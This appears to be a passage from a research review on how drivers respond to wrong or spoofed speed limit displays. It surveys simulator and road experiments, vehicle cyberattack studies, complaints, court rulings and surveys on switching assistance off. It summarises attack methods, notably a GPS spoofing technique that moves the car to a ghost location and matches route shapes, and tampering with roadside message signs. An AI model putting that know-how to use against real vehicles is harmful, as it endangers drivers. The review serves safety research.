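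The results also suggest that drivers were somewhat cautious, since they adjusted downwards more readily than upwards. Lee and colleagues suggest that people are more comfortable revising their judgement towards a safer speed. They cannot rule out that participants gave the answer they thought they should give, but doubt this was a major factor, because many chose speeds well above the posted limit.

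This caution protects drivers from a wrong display less than it seems to, because the researchers measured credibility against the speed drivers thought right, not the real limit. Drivers judged speeds above the legal limit appropriate on every group of roads with limits from 40 to 80 km/h. The false limits they followed averaged 75 km/h, slightly above the real average of 72. On a road with a limit of 70 where most drivers think 80 is right, a false 80 would look believable.

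Lee and Sheppard (2020) tested part of the range between 10% and 50% in *Effects of position of speed limit signs*. They showed 20 drivers photographs with limits about 30% below the speed that earlier participants had judged appropriate. With an ordinary roadside sign, the drivers chose speeds 19% above the limit shown. Adding a speed camera sign lowered their chosen speeds by an average of about 3 km/h across all the pictures, so the prospect of a fine affected how closely they followed the limit.

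Participants typed a speed while looking at a photograph instead of driving, and most were in their early twenties, but evidence from simulators supports the same conclusion. Lee and colleagues cite two studies in which people drove closer to the limit when it was credible. A simulator study for the New Zealand motoring organisation AA suggests that drivers choose their speed based on how the road looks unless there is a speed limit sign.

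In these photographs the limit was on a roadside sign or painted on the road, so it seemed to have legal authority. Drivers might give less weight to a number on the dashboard, particularly if the car has been wrong before. Or they might give it more weight, because it stays in view and the car may beep when they exceed it.

### The missing experiment

The main gap in this evidence is the lack of a direct test of a displayed limit that contradicts a visible sign. Several experiments with correct displays would have needed only one more condition to test this, in which the display showed a different number from the sign. They include experiments by the National Academies and by Payre and Diels, as well as *Estimating the risk associated with transportation technology using multifidelity simulation* (2017), which compared roadside signs alone, signs with a phone, and a phone alone.

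In a good version of the experiment, people would first get used to the display by driving for several sessions with a system that was right after, say, nine limit changes in ten. The number would change as the car passed the sign, as it does in production cars. Then, at a change with a clearly visible sign, the display would show the wrong limit. The size of the error, and whether it was too high or too low, would vary between drivers. A control group would drive the same road with no display.

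The researchers would record where the drivers looked and how fast they drove over the next few hundred metres. Afterwards they would ask what the limit had been. Together, these measures would separate three reactions that look similar in speed data alone:

- **The driver reads the sign and follows it.** The wrong display does no harm, apart from any distraction.
- **The driver reads the sign but follows the display.** The driver trusts the car over their own eyes, or assumes they misread the sign.
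- **The driver never looks at the sign and follows the display.** This is also over-reliance. Comparison with the control group would show whether the display had made drivers look less.

A further condition could hide the sign behind a lorry, where following the display would not count as over-reliance.

Such an experiment needs many people, because each participant provides only one clean observation. A driver who notices the first wrong number will be suspicious of the next one. Suppose 20% of drivers follow a large error and 40% follow a small one. The researchers would need about 80 drivers in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Jonsson and colleagues had 20 per group. Repeating the error with the same drivers would require fewer participants, but it would mainly measure how people behave once they know that the display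 can be wrong.

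## Studies of drivers during a cyberattack

No published experiment appears to have attacked the speed limit display itself, but researchers have falsified other information that drivers use, including the speedometer, warning lights, navigation directions and roadside messages. Some of these attacks are obvious at once, so the driver only has to decide what to do. The more relevant studies, which are fewer, use false information that looks normal, as a spoofed speed limit usually does, so the driver first has to discover that it is false.

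### An instrument panel attack on a real road

*Factors Influencing Driver Response Toward an Instrument Cluster Cyberattack* (Lanigan, 2025) describes an experiment on public roads in Fort Collins, Colorado. Fifty people drove a medium-sized truck, similar to a large rental removal truck, for 20 miles. They believed the study was about identifying drivers by their driving style.

About halfway through the drive, a researcher in the passenger seat secretly sent false messages to the instrument panel. The car was on a quiet road with a 40 mph limit and room to pull over. The speedometer and rev counter dropped to zero, all the warning lights came on, including the stop-engine light, and a tone beeped twice a second. The steering, brakes and engine worked normally. The attack lasted 60 seconds, or until the driver had stopped for at least five seconds.

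One group knew nothing about a possible attack, and a second knew that one might happen. The third knew this too and had instructions to check their surroundings, slow down, and pull over. Each group included six or seven professionals, such as firefighters and commercial truck drivers.

| Group | Ordinary drivers who stopped | Professionals who stopped | Average distance during the attack (ordinary / professional) |
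|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | 1 of 11 | 5 of 6 | 828 m / 520 m |
| Aware | 3 of 10 | 6 of 6 | 674 m / 312 m |
| Aware, with instructions | 10 of 10 | 7 of 7 | 224 m / 254 m |

Awareness alone may not have helped ordinary drivers, because the difference between 1 in 11 and 3 in 10 could easily be due to chance. The instructions clearly helped. If they had made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 3 in 10 and 10 in 10 would occur only about 0.3% of the time.

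Lanigan concludes that nine in ten ordinary drivers would keep going if they knew nothing about the attack. Only one of the 11 drivers in that group stopped, so the true share who would stop could be anywhere from under 1% to about 41%. Those who kept going may also have been more careful than the stop rate suggests. The group averaged 828 metres in the minute, or about 31 mph, compared with about 1,070 metres at 40 mph. Those who kept going probably drove a little faster than the average, because it includes the driver who stopped. They may have slowed down because of the attack, or they may already have been driving an unfamiliar truck below the limit.

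Drivers took an average of 30.3 seconds to lift their foot fully off the accelerator in the unaware group, 16.1 in the aware group and 7.5 in the aware group that was also given instructions. The difference between the two aware groups was not statistically significant. Drivers who never fully lifted their foot were counted as taking 60 seconds. A few such drivers raise the average a lot, so 30.3 seconds is not how long people took to notice the attack.

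The third group had a perfect score because the researchers told these drivers to pull over, then measured whether they did so later in the same session. The result shows that people can follow three short instructions on the day they receive them, but it doesn't show whether they would remember them a year later.

One weakness of the design is that Lanigan assigned drivers at random to only two of the three groups, having filled the unaware group first so that its members would not hear about the attack. Another is that the researcher's presence may have affected how drivers responded, as Lanigan acknowledges. A calm passenger could have reassured them that nothing serious was wrong. A journal article, *Impact of Cyber Threat Awareness on Driver Response*, reports the same experiment with the same figures, so it is not separate evidence.

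### Training and warnings in a simulator

A driver can learn what to do before an attack, as in Colorado, or the car can give instructions during one. Wang, Parker and colleagues (2024) compared these approaches at the University of Massachusetts in *A simulator study assessing the effectiveness of training and warning systems*. They divided 32 drivers aged 18 to 26 into four groups of eight, which received training, warnings, both or neither. This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who tested sign attacks on production cars.

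The training was a slide presentation of 10 to 15 minutes just before the drives. It explained what attackers can do to a car and asked drivers how they would react in five situations. Everyone then met three attacks in the same order, on a road with a 35 mph limit:

- **Siren.** An emergency siren sounded with no emergency vehicle nearby.
- **Dashboard lights.** The "check engine" and airbag lights went on and off at random after a beep.
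- **Lane change.** The experimenter took control and made the car weave between lanes.

In the first two drives, the warning was a symbol and a voice saying that comfort and convenience might be affected. In the third, the voice told the driver to slow down and prepare to pull over.

The table shows how far average speed fell after each attack. Each column combines two groups, for up to 16 drivers.

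| Attack | No training | Training | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siren | 7.6 mph | 12.9 mph | 8.9 mph | 10.7 mph |
| Dashboard lights | 0.9 mph | 6.3 mph | 3.6 mph | 3.4 mph |
| Lane change | 9.8 mph | 14.7 mph | 9.4 mph | 15.4 mph |

Training had a significant effect on how much drivers slowed down only with the dashboard lights, and warnings had a significant effect only with the lane change. The dashboard lights are the closest of the three to a false display, and drivers without training hardly reacted to them.

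The warnings probably worked in the lane-change drive because only that message told drivers what to do. In *How do drivers respond to vehicle cyberattacks?* (2022), Parker, Zhang and colleagues used video of the drivers from the same experiment and found that they looked at the warnings whenever they appeared but did not necessarily act on them. Timing may partly explain this. Wang and colleagues state that each attack lasted 2 to 4 seconds and that the warning came about 5 seconds after the attack began, so the first burst may have ended before the driver heard the warning.

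Drivers with training were much more likely to pull over. Parker and colleagues estimate that training alone multiplied the odds by about 6.6 compared with no help. But drivers should also pull over for a real ambulance, so pulling over in the drive with the siren does not show that a driver had recognised an attack.

Wang and colleagues also found that after the siren, trained drivers checked their mirrors and moved their hands on the wheel less often than untrained drivers, 4.6 times on average compared with 8.3. They suggest that training led people to slow down at once without looking around, which would be a dangerous side effect. But pulling over ended the drive for most drivers, so trained drivers probably had less time to check their mirrors, which could also explain the difference.

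The statistics for the lane-change drive imply that the speed analysis included only 22 of the 32 drivers. Because the order was fixed, by the third drive every driver had already met two strange events at the same point on the road and could expect another.

Petkac (2026), in *Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks*, used a better comparison at Old Dominion University. Drivers in a simulator of automated driving received either attack training or a placebo programme, so both groups had some preparation. Both groups then faced three types of attack, which Petkac calls behavioural, informational and system hacking. Trained drivers looked more often at information relevant to the attack and controlled the car more steadily. The thesis abstract gives no sample size and does not break the results down by type of attack. As in Massachusetts, the training had people make mistakes, learn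 how to avoid them and then practise. Here, though, it seems to have made drivers look more rather than less.

### Better recognition or more stopping

Training can change behaviour without making drivers better at recognising an attack. Lanigan draws on signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two situations apart from how ready they are to act. The usual measure of the first is

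*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *H* is the share of attacks to which a driver reacts, *F* is the share of harmless events to which the driver reacts in the same way, and *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations.

Suppose one driver stops for 9% of attacks and 0.4% of harmless faults, and another stops for 90% of attacks and 50% of harmless faults. Both have a *d*′ of about 1.3, which means they are about equally good at telling an attack from a fault, but the second driver is more willing to stop.

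Neither the Colorado nor the Massachusetts experiment included a harmless fault, so *F* is unknown in both. *F* hardly matters when the speedometer is dead and every warning light is on, because stopping is sensible whatever the cause. It matters much more for speed limits. In the MG ZS that Thatcham's engineers tested, a driver trained to pull over whenever the display looked wrong would have had a reason to stop after about one in four limit changes. The useful response to a wrong limit is to ignore the display until the driver can read the next sign, and neither experiment trained anyone to do that.

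### Silent and explicit failures in an automated car

*Under pressure* (Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell, 2023), a simulator study at Coventry University, compared an obvious attack with a failure that drivers could miss. Of the 38 people recruited, 37 completed the study. Each person rode in a car that drove itself on a motorway while they did a word search on paper. The car never asked them to take over, but they could do so at any time.

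Each participant took three drives, one with the silent failure, one with the explicit failure and one with no failure. Both failures occurred as the car overtook another vehicle. In the silent failure, the turn signals did not appear on the central screen or the instrument panel. In the explicit failure, the central screen showed ransomware, software that locks up data and demands money. It addressed the participant by name, demanded £200 in Bitcoin and offered a button to pay after the trip. It did not affect how the car drove.

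| Response | Silent failure | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|
| Took control of the car | 6 | 9 |
| Went back to the word search | 32 | 24 |

Nobody took control in the drive without a failure. The difference between 6 and 9 was not significant, but the difference in returning to the word search was significant. The ransomware therefore disturbed people more than the missing signals did, though most people still let the car drive.

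In the silent failure, drivers may have noticed the missing signals and judged them unimportant, or they may never have looked up from the puzzle. The study's measures cannot distinguish between these explanations. The six who took over may have been reacting to the overtaking manoeuvre as a whole rather than to the missing signals, although this is less likely because no one took over in the normal drive.

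Taking over was not necessarily safer. One participant took control after the ransomware appeared and crashed about 4 seconds later, although the car had been driving normally. One crash can't show how often this happens, but it shows how an alarming message can cause harm even when the attack doesn't affect the car's controls. The simulator software failed to record driving data for five people in the silent condition and four in the explicit one.

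The evidence on trust is inconsistent. Payre and colleagues found no significant difference in trust ratings between the three drives, although people who took control after a failure reported less trust than those who did not. *Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions of digital displays*, a companion paper that also describes 38 participants, reports that trust fell after both failures, especially the explicit one. *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions* reports a similar pattern among 50 people in a simulated robo-taxi, although they were passengers with no driving decisions to make. Passive attacks reduced their trust, and active attacks produced stronger negative reactions.

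Colorado State University's *Take the wheel or let the car drive autonomously?* describes a simulator study of four attacks on a car in autonomous mode, including stickers on a stop sign that kept the car's sensor from recognising it. The stickers only slightly obscured the sign, so a driver who was watching the road could still see it and brake. According to Lanigan, the resulting paper found that knowledge of cybersecurity was important in whether people took over. A wrong speed limit may never become as obvious to the driver as a stop sign that the car fails to slow down for.

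### False directions that drivers followed

The best evidence on plausible false information comes from navigation. In 2018 Zeng, Liu and colleagues showed in *All Your GPS Are Belong To Us* how a three-step attack could send a driver to the wrong place without giving an impossible instruction.

1. The attacker transmits false satellite signals that are stronger than the real ones. The driver's phone then places the car at a nearby "ghost" location.
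2. The navigation app works out a new route from the ghost location to the driver's destination.
3. The attacker has chosen the ghost location so that this route has the same shape as a real route from the car's true position. When the app says to turn right, there is a right turn ahead, but it leads somewhere else.

The equipment cost about $223 and worked at 40 to 50 metres. The team's software used records of 600 taxi trips in Manhattan and Boston and found an average of 1,547 possible attack routes per trip.

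To see whether drivers would notice false location data, the researchers tested 20 people in the United States and 20 in China, telling them they were trying out driving software. The participants played a modified truck-driving game set in Budapest, a city they did not know, and delivered packages by following Google Maps on a real phone. For legal and ethical reasons, the false data came from an app instead of a radio signal. The correct route used only local roads, while the false one included a highway, so drivers had a clear chance to notice the difference.

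Participants drove the same route up to four times, in rain and clear weather, by night and by day. Thirty-eight of the 40 (95%) followed the false directions to the wrong destination every time. With a sample of this size, the true rate for similar people could be between about 83% and 99%.

The two who noticed had compared the map with the road. One was on a highway beside a petrol station when he saw that the map showed a local road with no petrol station. He then checked the street signs, and the names did not match either. The other noticed that the map showed the wrong type of road.

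For the other 38, several habits helped the attacker. People mostly use navigation where they don't know the roads. Among the Americans who answered the question, 13 said they relied on the voice, 11 on visual cues such as arrows, and only 6 on text such as street names. Almost everyone noticed that the phone lost its signal for about 30 seconds at the start of the attack, but they carried on. In interviews, 95% of participants said they had experienced GPS faults in real life, so this one did not seem suspicious.

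Drivers could dismiss a spoofed speed limit as another ordinary error. The spoofed limit does little harm if past errors have taught them to read the signs, but drivers who have learned to wait for the display to correct itself may follow the false limit in the meantime.

Following the false route was over-reliance in the sense used for road signs, because the simulator showed legible street names and checking them would have revealed the error. But checking was harder and less worthwhile than in real life, because the names were Hungarian and participants steered with a keyboard and mouse. Each completed delivery also made the false route more familiar, so the four drives were not independent chances to notice the attack, and nobody noticed it after the second drive. However, half the participants had a computer science background, and Zeng and colleagues argue that the general public would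 be easier to fool.

A driver can check a speed limit with one look at a sign, so in that respect it is easier to check than a route. But a driver who misses the sign may not pass another for a kilometre or more, while a driver on a false route keeps passing new street names and landmarks.

### False messages on roadside signs

An attacker can also change an electronic sign that drivers read for themselves. Kelarestaghi, Ermagun and colleagues (2020), in *Choice of speed under compromised Dynamic Message Signs*, note that people had tampered with more than two dozen such signs in the United States. They surveyed 4,302 American drivers online in late 2018 and asked how likely each would be to ignore a message, speed up, slow down or stop.

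Two of the messages were realistic. One reported a road closure due to police activity, and the other reported heavy traffic due to an accident. The remaining two, "Zombies ahead run!" and "Read the News Today, Oh Boy!", imitated known pranks. More than 70% of participants said they would slow down for the road closure, and answers for heavy traffic were similar. About half said they would ignore the pranks. Drivers who trusted message signs more were less likely to say they would ignore the road closure.

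The survey measures how people say they react to signs in general, not how well they detect false ones. A false closure message looks exactly like a real one, and slowing down is the right response to a real one, so the result does not show that 70% of drivers are gullible.

People may also act differently from how they say they would. Kelarestaghi and colleagues cite two studies of actual behaviour, neither of which involved an attack. Erke and colleagues measured the speeds of 3,342 vehicles on real roads and found high compliance with genuine messages. Harms and colleagues put 32 people in a simulator and found that they slowed down significantly while reading messages that had nothing to do with traffic. A prank message could therefore disturb traffic even if nobody believed it, because drivers slow down to read it. Consistent with this, people in the survey who said they might photograph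 the zombie message, or call or text about it, were more likely to say they would slow down.

Waniek, Raman and colleagues (2020), in *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks*, showed 3,301 people a text message about an accident that advised drivers to use another road. On a scale from 0 to 10, 89% rated their likelihood of following it at 6 or higher. People may not do what they say they would, so the researchers tried several shares of drivers who obeyed when they simulated an attack on ten places in Chicago. The number of trips delayed by an hour or more rose from about 1,100 if 25% obeyed to about 29,300 if 75% did, so the estimated harm depends heavily on how many drivers act on their stated intentions.

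### Obvious and plausible attacks

The experiments differ most in what a driver would need to notice. The last row of the table adds a spoofed speed limit for comparison.

| False information | What the driver sees in the car | What reveals the error |
|---|---|---|
| Dead speedometer and every warning light (Lanigan) | An obvious fault | The truck is still moving |
| Ransomware (Payre and colleagues) | A message announcing the attack | The message itself |
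| Missing turn signals (Payre and colleagues) | An absence that is easy to overlook | Watching the display while the car overtakes |
| False position (Zeng and colleagues) | Believable directions after a brief loss of signal | Street names, landmarks and type of road |
| False speed limit | A believable number | The real sign, if there is one and the driver saw it |

Studies of obvious attacks measure how drivers respond once they know something is wrong, while studies of plausible attacks mainly measure whether drivers notice. A good response to an obvious attack is weak evidence that drivers would notice a plausible one. In Colorado, all 17 drivers with instructions stopped the truck, but the same instructions would not have helped the drivers in the Budapest simulation, because they did not know anything was wrong.

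Most of the experimental evidence concerns attacks that drivers could hardly miss. The evidence on plausible attacks against people who were driving comes largely from one navigation study with 40 participants. The silent failure in Coventry involved people who were not driving at the time, and the surveys recorded no driving. The strongest evidence for training also comes from obvious attacks. Petkac's informational attacks may have been subtler, but the published summary does not describe them.

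A project by Morgan State and Clemson universities should add evidence on plausible attacks. Drivers in two simulators will receive false blind-spot warnings, false traffic-light timings and notice of a traffic light that does not exist, according to the project record, *Investigating Driver Behavior Under Cyberattacks in Connected Vehicle Environments* (2026), from TraCR, an American research centre for transport security. The non-existent light resembles an appearing attack on a road sign, because the driver has to decide whether to believe the car or the empty road ahead. The project began in April 2026 and should finish in March 2027, and its record lists no results so far.

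## Drivers' complaints, court cases and surveys

Owners may use a speed limit display for years, while participants in simulator studies use one for minutes. Complaints, court cases and surveys can therefore show how people treat a display that has been wrong many times, although owners report only the errors they notice.

### Two cars that acted on a misreading

In *Kia EV9 Owner Says 'It Was Time to Get Up to 90 MPH'*, Washington, a motoring journalist, retells a Reddit post by a driver in New York's Hudson Valley who has two electric Kias. The driver's EV9 misread signs for routes 9D and 9H as speed limits and displayed 90 or 95 mph. According to the post, the other car, an EV6 whose adaptive cruise control can follow the displayed limit, tried to speed up to 90 mph at least once. The headline suggests instead that the EV9 accelerated.

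In the EV9, the driver noticed the wrong number and considered it harmless because a person was controlling the speed. The post does not explain how the driver stepped in when the EV6 sped up. Pressing the brake would normally cancel cruise control.

Another EV6 owner reported seeing the same 95 mph error a couple of times and said the automatic adjustment works only at 45 mph and above. That threshold, like the similar one in Kia's Tasman, gives no protection against a false limit of 90 mph on a fast road. One reader disputed the story, arguing that the driver, not the sign, sets the top speed, but they may have had a version of the function that only prompts the driver.

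No American road has a limit above 85 mph, according to Streetsblog USA's *Most Drivers Want Their Cars to Alert Them* (2024). A filter for non-existent limits, as Thatcham's engineer proposed, would therefore have rejected both the 90 and 95 mph readings.

In *My Volkswagen Suddenly Slams On The Brakes At 80 MPH*, Washington quotes a driver whose car braked hard while on cruise control at 130 km/h, with other traffic nearby. The driver blamed a 30 km/h sign on a parallel road. The driver also complained that the system applied limits meant for heavy lorries, trailers and exit ramps, and changed speed without the driver's confirmation.

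The account again does not include how the driver intervened. Afterwards the driver looked for a way to turn the function off. A button on the steering wheel switched between two cruise modes, but the function was active in both, and the setting to turn it off was deep in the menus.

The post gives no braking rate. At 3 m/s², the most that European rules allow for ISA with speed control, a car slows from 130 to about 108 km/h in two seconds. If the driver behind takes four seconds to react, the gap between the cars shrinks by 24 metres.

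Each story is one person's unverified account. Washington took both from Reddit and presents no vehicle data, video or response from the carmaker to support them. They are plausible because Kia's and Honda's lists of limitations include similar errors, but they don't show how often such errors happen.

The errors were also too large to miss. Drivers are much less likely to post about a smaller error, such as a car showing 40 in a 30 zone.

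### Complaint and crash records

Consumer organisations receive similar reports. *Car safety tech driving motorists round the bend*, from Which?, mentions hundreds of complaints in a year about how cars behaved, though these cover every kind of driver assistance. One came from the 75-year-old owner of a Hyundai i20, who said the car constantly misread speed limits and once showed 80 mph in a 30 mph zone. Hyundai replied that driving conditions can affect its systems and that the driver remains responsible for watching the speed limit.

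The largest official collection comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal vehicle-safety agency. In *A Holistic Inquiry of Intelligent Speed-Assist Technology*, Ghanipoor Machiani, Baradaran and Jahangiri (2025) searched more than 2 million NHTSA complaints and nearly 300,000 recall records. They kept the 100,477 complaints and 6,003 recall records they considered relevant to ISA. Those complaints mention 10,606 crashes, 7,534 injuries and 726 deaths.

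These totals provide almost no information about misread signs. The search terms included "throttle", "cruise control" and "speeding", so the results include stuck accelerators and other mechanical faults. The complaints date back to 1949, and those about speed control peaked around 2004, four years before Opel offered the first car with a sign-reading camera. Ghanipoor Machiani and colleagues put 18% of the complaints under "sensor or map error", but many of a car's sensors have nothing to do with signs. The word "mapping" appears only 21 times and can also refer to engine software.

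No investigator appears to have publicly attributed an injury crash to a misread speed limit sign. A search of individual crash and recall files for this particular fault might still find one. There are also several reasons why the records might miss such a crash:

- **The statistics don't cover the driver's reasons.** IIHS explains that a national sample of American crashes defines speeding as exceeding the limit, driving too fast for conditions, or racing. A driver misled by the display would count as exceeding the limit, like any other.
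- **The evidence disappears.** The wrong number is gone once the car reads the next sign, unless the car stored it or a camera filmed the dashboard.
- **The driver may not know.** Someone who never saw the real sign has no reason to think the display was wrong.
- **Speed is rarely the only cause.** If a child runs into the road, a wrong limit may turn a near miss into a collision, but the police will record the child as the immediate cause.

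In 2024, 11,288 people died in speed-related crashes in the United States, according to IIHS. If a misread speed limit had contributed to one in a thousand of those deaths, that would be about 11 deaths, and the records could list all of them as ordinary speeding.

### Court rulings on drivers who blamed the car

The closest known ruling comes from Norway. Carscoops' *Man Banned From Driving After Blaming His Tesla For Doing The Speeding* (2025) reports that police recorded a Tesla driver travelling 40 km/h over the 50 km/h limit at a tunnel exit. He told the court he had set Autopilot to follow the speed limit and it had failed to slow down for the 70 and 50 km/h zones. He also claimed that no signs showed the temporary reduction.

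The court rejected both arguments. The police, the control centre and other road users had not reported any problem with the signs. The court also held that a driver must know the speed limit at all times and would be negligent to rely on the car for it.

If the driver's account was true, the driver relied too heavily on the car, because the signs were there to read. But a driver facing a ban has a motive to blame the car, and the report doesn't show what the Tesla displayed.

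In November 2018 the Higher Regional Court of Bamberg, Germany, had taken a similar view of another assistance system. A driver who had followed too closely said he had trusted his car's distance-keeping function. The court found such trust incompatible with a driver's duties, according to Verkehrsrecht aktuell's *Nicht geschütztes Vertrauen auf sog. Abstandspiloten* (2019). The driver therefore could not claim a momentary lapse, which German courts can treat as a mitigating factor.

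Ordinary speeding cases depend on the roadside sign. The district court in Altötting (AG Altötting, 2023) heard the case of a driver who was doing 77 km/h, after a deduction for measuring error, where the limit was 50. The court reasoned that a careful driver would have seen the sign. The case did not involve an in-car display, but a driver who blamed one would presumably have to explain why the sign was impossible to see.

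*Algemene argumenten* (Openbaar Ministerie, 2023) collects the standard replies that Dutch prosecutors use for appeals against speeding fines. Prosecutors reject the argument that the road looked like a faster one, because official signs determine the limit. Drivers also cannot rely on the speed limits shown on some of the small distance posts beside Dutch roads, because the posts are not official speed signs. The replies do not mention dashboards, but a limit displayed by the car is unlikely to be a defence if one posted by the road authority is not.

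The same document gives prosecutors minimum distances between a sign and a speed check, such as 140 metres for a 50 km/h limit. Prosecutors allow shorter distances at junctions. A driver who arrives at 80 km/h and waits two seconds for the display to change has used 44 of the 140 metres. That leaves room to slow down, so a short display delay should not usually lead to a fine. A missed sign could, because the display may stay wrong well past the speed check.

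Volvo Cars' *Road signs and speeding response* also leaves responsibility with the driver, as Kia's manual does.

Under these rulings and policies, a driver who sped because of a false display gains little by saying so and may even be admitting negligence. Many cases of over-reliance could therefore end with a paid fine and no mention of the display, which would leave them out of the evidence.

### What drivers say they would accept

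American drivers are fairly open to speed assistance in principle. *ISA in the USA?* (Reagan and Cicchino, 2025), a survey by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that over 60% would accept a system with audible and visual warnings and about half would accept one that slowed the car. Streetsblog USA reported in 2024 that 51% would accept a system that makes the accelerator harder to press and 48% would accept one that limits speed, citing the same survey.

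About 80% of participants would accept an audible alert at 10 mph over the limit, but only 30% would accept one at 1 or 2 mph over. Even a perfectly accurate system would therefore irritate many drivers if it sounded as soon as they passed the limit. Few American cars had ISA at the time, so many participants were probably judging a system they had never used.

A survey sometimes attributed to TU Delft supports the same conclusion. Kaye, Watson-Brown and colleagues (2024) questioned 680 drivers in Australia for *Perceived effectiveness of traditional and technology-based speeding-related countermeasures*. Queensland University of Technology ran the study, and one of the five researchers worked at Delft. About half the drivers (50.4%) said they often drove 1 to 5 km/h over the limit on 100 km/h roads, and 40.7% said the same about 60 km/h roads.

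Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely various measures were to help them keep to the speed limit. The table shows the lowest and highest averages across five groups, four of which imagined driving on a particular type of road.

| Measure | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Police and speed cameras | 5.9–6.2 |
| Checking the speedometer, limits painted on the road, more frequent signs | 5.0–5.3 |
| Cruise control, adaptive cruise control and ISA | 4.1–5.2 |
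| Audible alerts, navigation systems and phone apps | 4.6–4.8 |

The drivers surveyed trusted their own reading of the road and the speedometer more than alerts from the car. But only 11.3% had intelligent speed assistance (ISA) in the car they drove most, and a third gave their knowledge of it the lowest possible rating. The researchers recruited mainly through online advertisements and among students, so the sample does not represent Australian drivers as a whole.

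Neither survey measured how acceptance changes after a driver has seen the system make mistakes. Ghanipoor Machiani and colleagues came closer when they asked 286 Californian drivers about their concerns. Inaccurate speed limit detection, loss of control and malfunctions were among the most common.

### How many drivers switch it off

In June 2026 Thatcham's chief executive, Jonathan Hewett, said that a system which misreads speed limits frustrates and distracts drivers, "and they turn it off" (Doyle, 2026, *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don't trust them*). However, Thatcham's tests measured accuracy and did not count how many drivers switched the systems off.

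Which? surveyed 1,561 British car owners in January 2025. Of those who had speed assistance, 46% switched it off at least some of the time, and most of those who did so said they felt they didn't need it. This doesn't directly support Thatcham's explanation, but it doesn't rule it out either, since drivers may feel no need for a system because it is often wrong.

A table in *Choosing a new vehicle*, by the British road-safety charity Brake, shows a much lower figure: 10.9% of drivers had switched off ISA. If that percentage includes people whose cars do not have ISA, it understates the share of ISA users who switch it off.

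In *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024), observers checked the settings of cars that customers brought in for service at ten dealerships around Washington, DC, between August and October 2023. The cars came from six manufacturers, and all their systems kept the last setting when the driver restarted the car.

| Source | What it counted | Result |
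|---|---|---|
| Which? | Users who switch speed assistance off at least sometimes | 46% |
| Brake | Drivers who have switched off ISA | 10.9% |
| Cox and colleagues | Cars with the display and warnings both off | 16% of 1,214 |
| Cox and colleagues | Cars with the display on but warnings off | 14% of 1,214 |
| Cox and colleagues | Cars with an available audible alert off | 86% of 763 |

Many of the 86% may never have heard the sound, so the figure may not mean that they rejected it. The manual for a 2017 Mazda says the display is on and the warning is off by default. Mazdas made up about a third of the cars in the wider study, and only 2% of them had the audible alert on. Cox and colleagues suggest that factory settings explain part of the difference between brands.

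Cox and colleagues' data also allow a rough check on Thatcham's statement. If errors were the main reason for switching off, older cars should have their warnings off more often, because their sign recognition is probably worse and their maps are more likely to be out of date. Instead, with each additional year of a car's age, its speed warning was 5% more likely to be on and its audible alert 23% more likely. This is weak evidence against Thatcham's view, because changes in factory settings or in the alert sounds could explain it, and nobody measured how accurately these cars read signs.

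Research on other systems supports Thatcham. Cox and colleagues cite a study in which drivers were more likely to leave a lane-keeping system on if it consistently detected the lane lines, and a simulator study in which drivers preferred a lane warning with fewer false alarms. Drivers probably react to speed warnings in at least a somewhat similar way.

In *Traffic sign recognition and ISA*, motoring journalist Schwarzer describes two separate problems, unpleasant sounds and wrong limits. A Hyundai Ioniq 6 annoyed him by beeping every time the limit changed and several more times when he exceeded it, but he did not accuse it of misreading signs. An MG4 misread limits so often that he had to switch the system off. A survey that asks only whether drivers switch ISA off does not distinguish between these two problems.

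### Under-reliance and over-reliance together

Complaints and switched-off systems suggest that drivers rely on the systems too little, whereas a wrong display is dangerous mainly when drivers rely on it too much. Both problems can occur in the same car. A driver who turns off an annoying tone but leaves the display on loses the speeding alert and can still follow a wrong limit. Drivers seem happy to keep a display that gives no warning. Of 124 Hondas that could display the limit but not give a warning, 119 had the display on.

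Drivers also differ in how they respond to errors. One Kia owner in the Reddit discussion thought it was risky to let a car set its speed from signs. The owner who had seen the 95 mph error a couple of times still liked the automatic changes between 45 and 55 mph, although he often overrode them and was thinking of disabling the function. The Norwegian driver said he let the car set its speed.

A car's error rate may matter as much as the driver's character. Schwarzer switched off the system in the MG4, but in a BMW iX2 that misread only one sign, he liked letting adaptive cruise control adopt the limits automatically. Relying on a more reliable system is sensible, but it leaves the driver less prepared for the rare error.

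The total harm therefore need not fall in step with the number of errors. Let *r* be the share of limit changes at which the driver goes by the display without checking the sign. Multiplying *r* by the display's error rate gives the share at which the driver follows a wrong limit, if the two are independent. Using the error rates from Thatcham's road tests and invented values for *r*:

- **MG ZS, driver relies on the display at 20% of changes:** 0.257 × 0.2 ≈ 5.1%
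- **BMW i5, driver relies on the display at 60% of changes:** 0.097 × 0.6 ≈ 5.8%

In this example, the driver of the more accurate car, the BMW, follows slightly more wrong limits. But that driver also gets a correct limit from the display at 54% of changes, compared with 15% in the MG, so the BMW's system may still be much more useful. It is unknown whether real drivers differ this much in how heavily they rely on the display.

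A single driver could show the same split between familiar and unfamiliar roads. Drivers notice more errors on roads they know, so most of their complaints would be about the roads where the display is least likely to mislead them.

Frequent errors may keep some drivers alert. Michael Passingham, a car expert at Which?, drove 11 cars in three months, and one wrongly indicated that he was 50 mph over the limit. He learned where each car needed extra attention, and thought that even inaccurate systems make people drive more consciously. But he changed cars every week or two and expected each one to have faults. An owner who has driven the same car for a year without noticing an error is not reminded to pay attention in this way.

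## How warnings should be designed when the reading may be wrong

A driver who hears enough false warnings may ignore the correct ones or switch the system off. Better warning design can reduce how often reading errors disturb the driver and how much harm they cause, though it can't correct the errors themselves.

### How misreadings become false warnings

Suppose a car passes 100 speed limit changes and displays the correct limit after 90 of them. Five of the ten misreadings are too high and five are too low. The driver is above the posted limit at 20 of the changes, and the car misreads the limit at those 20 as often as at the others.

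- **Correct warnings.** The driver should get 20. In 5% of those cases the displayed limit is too high and the car stays silent, which leaves 19.
- **False warnings.** The driver is within the posted limit at the other 80 changes. In 5% of those cases the displayed limit is too low, so the car gives 4 false warnings.

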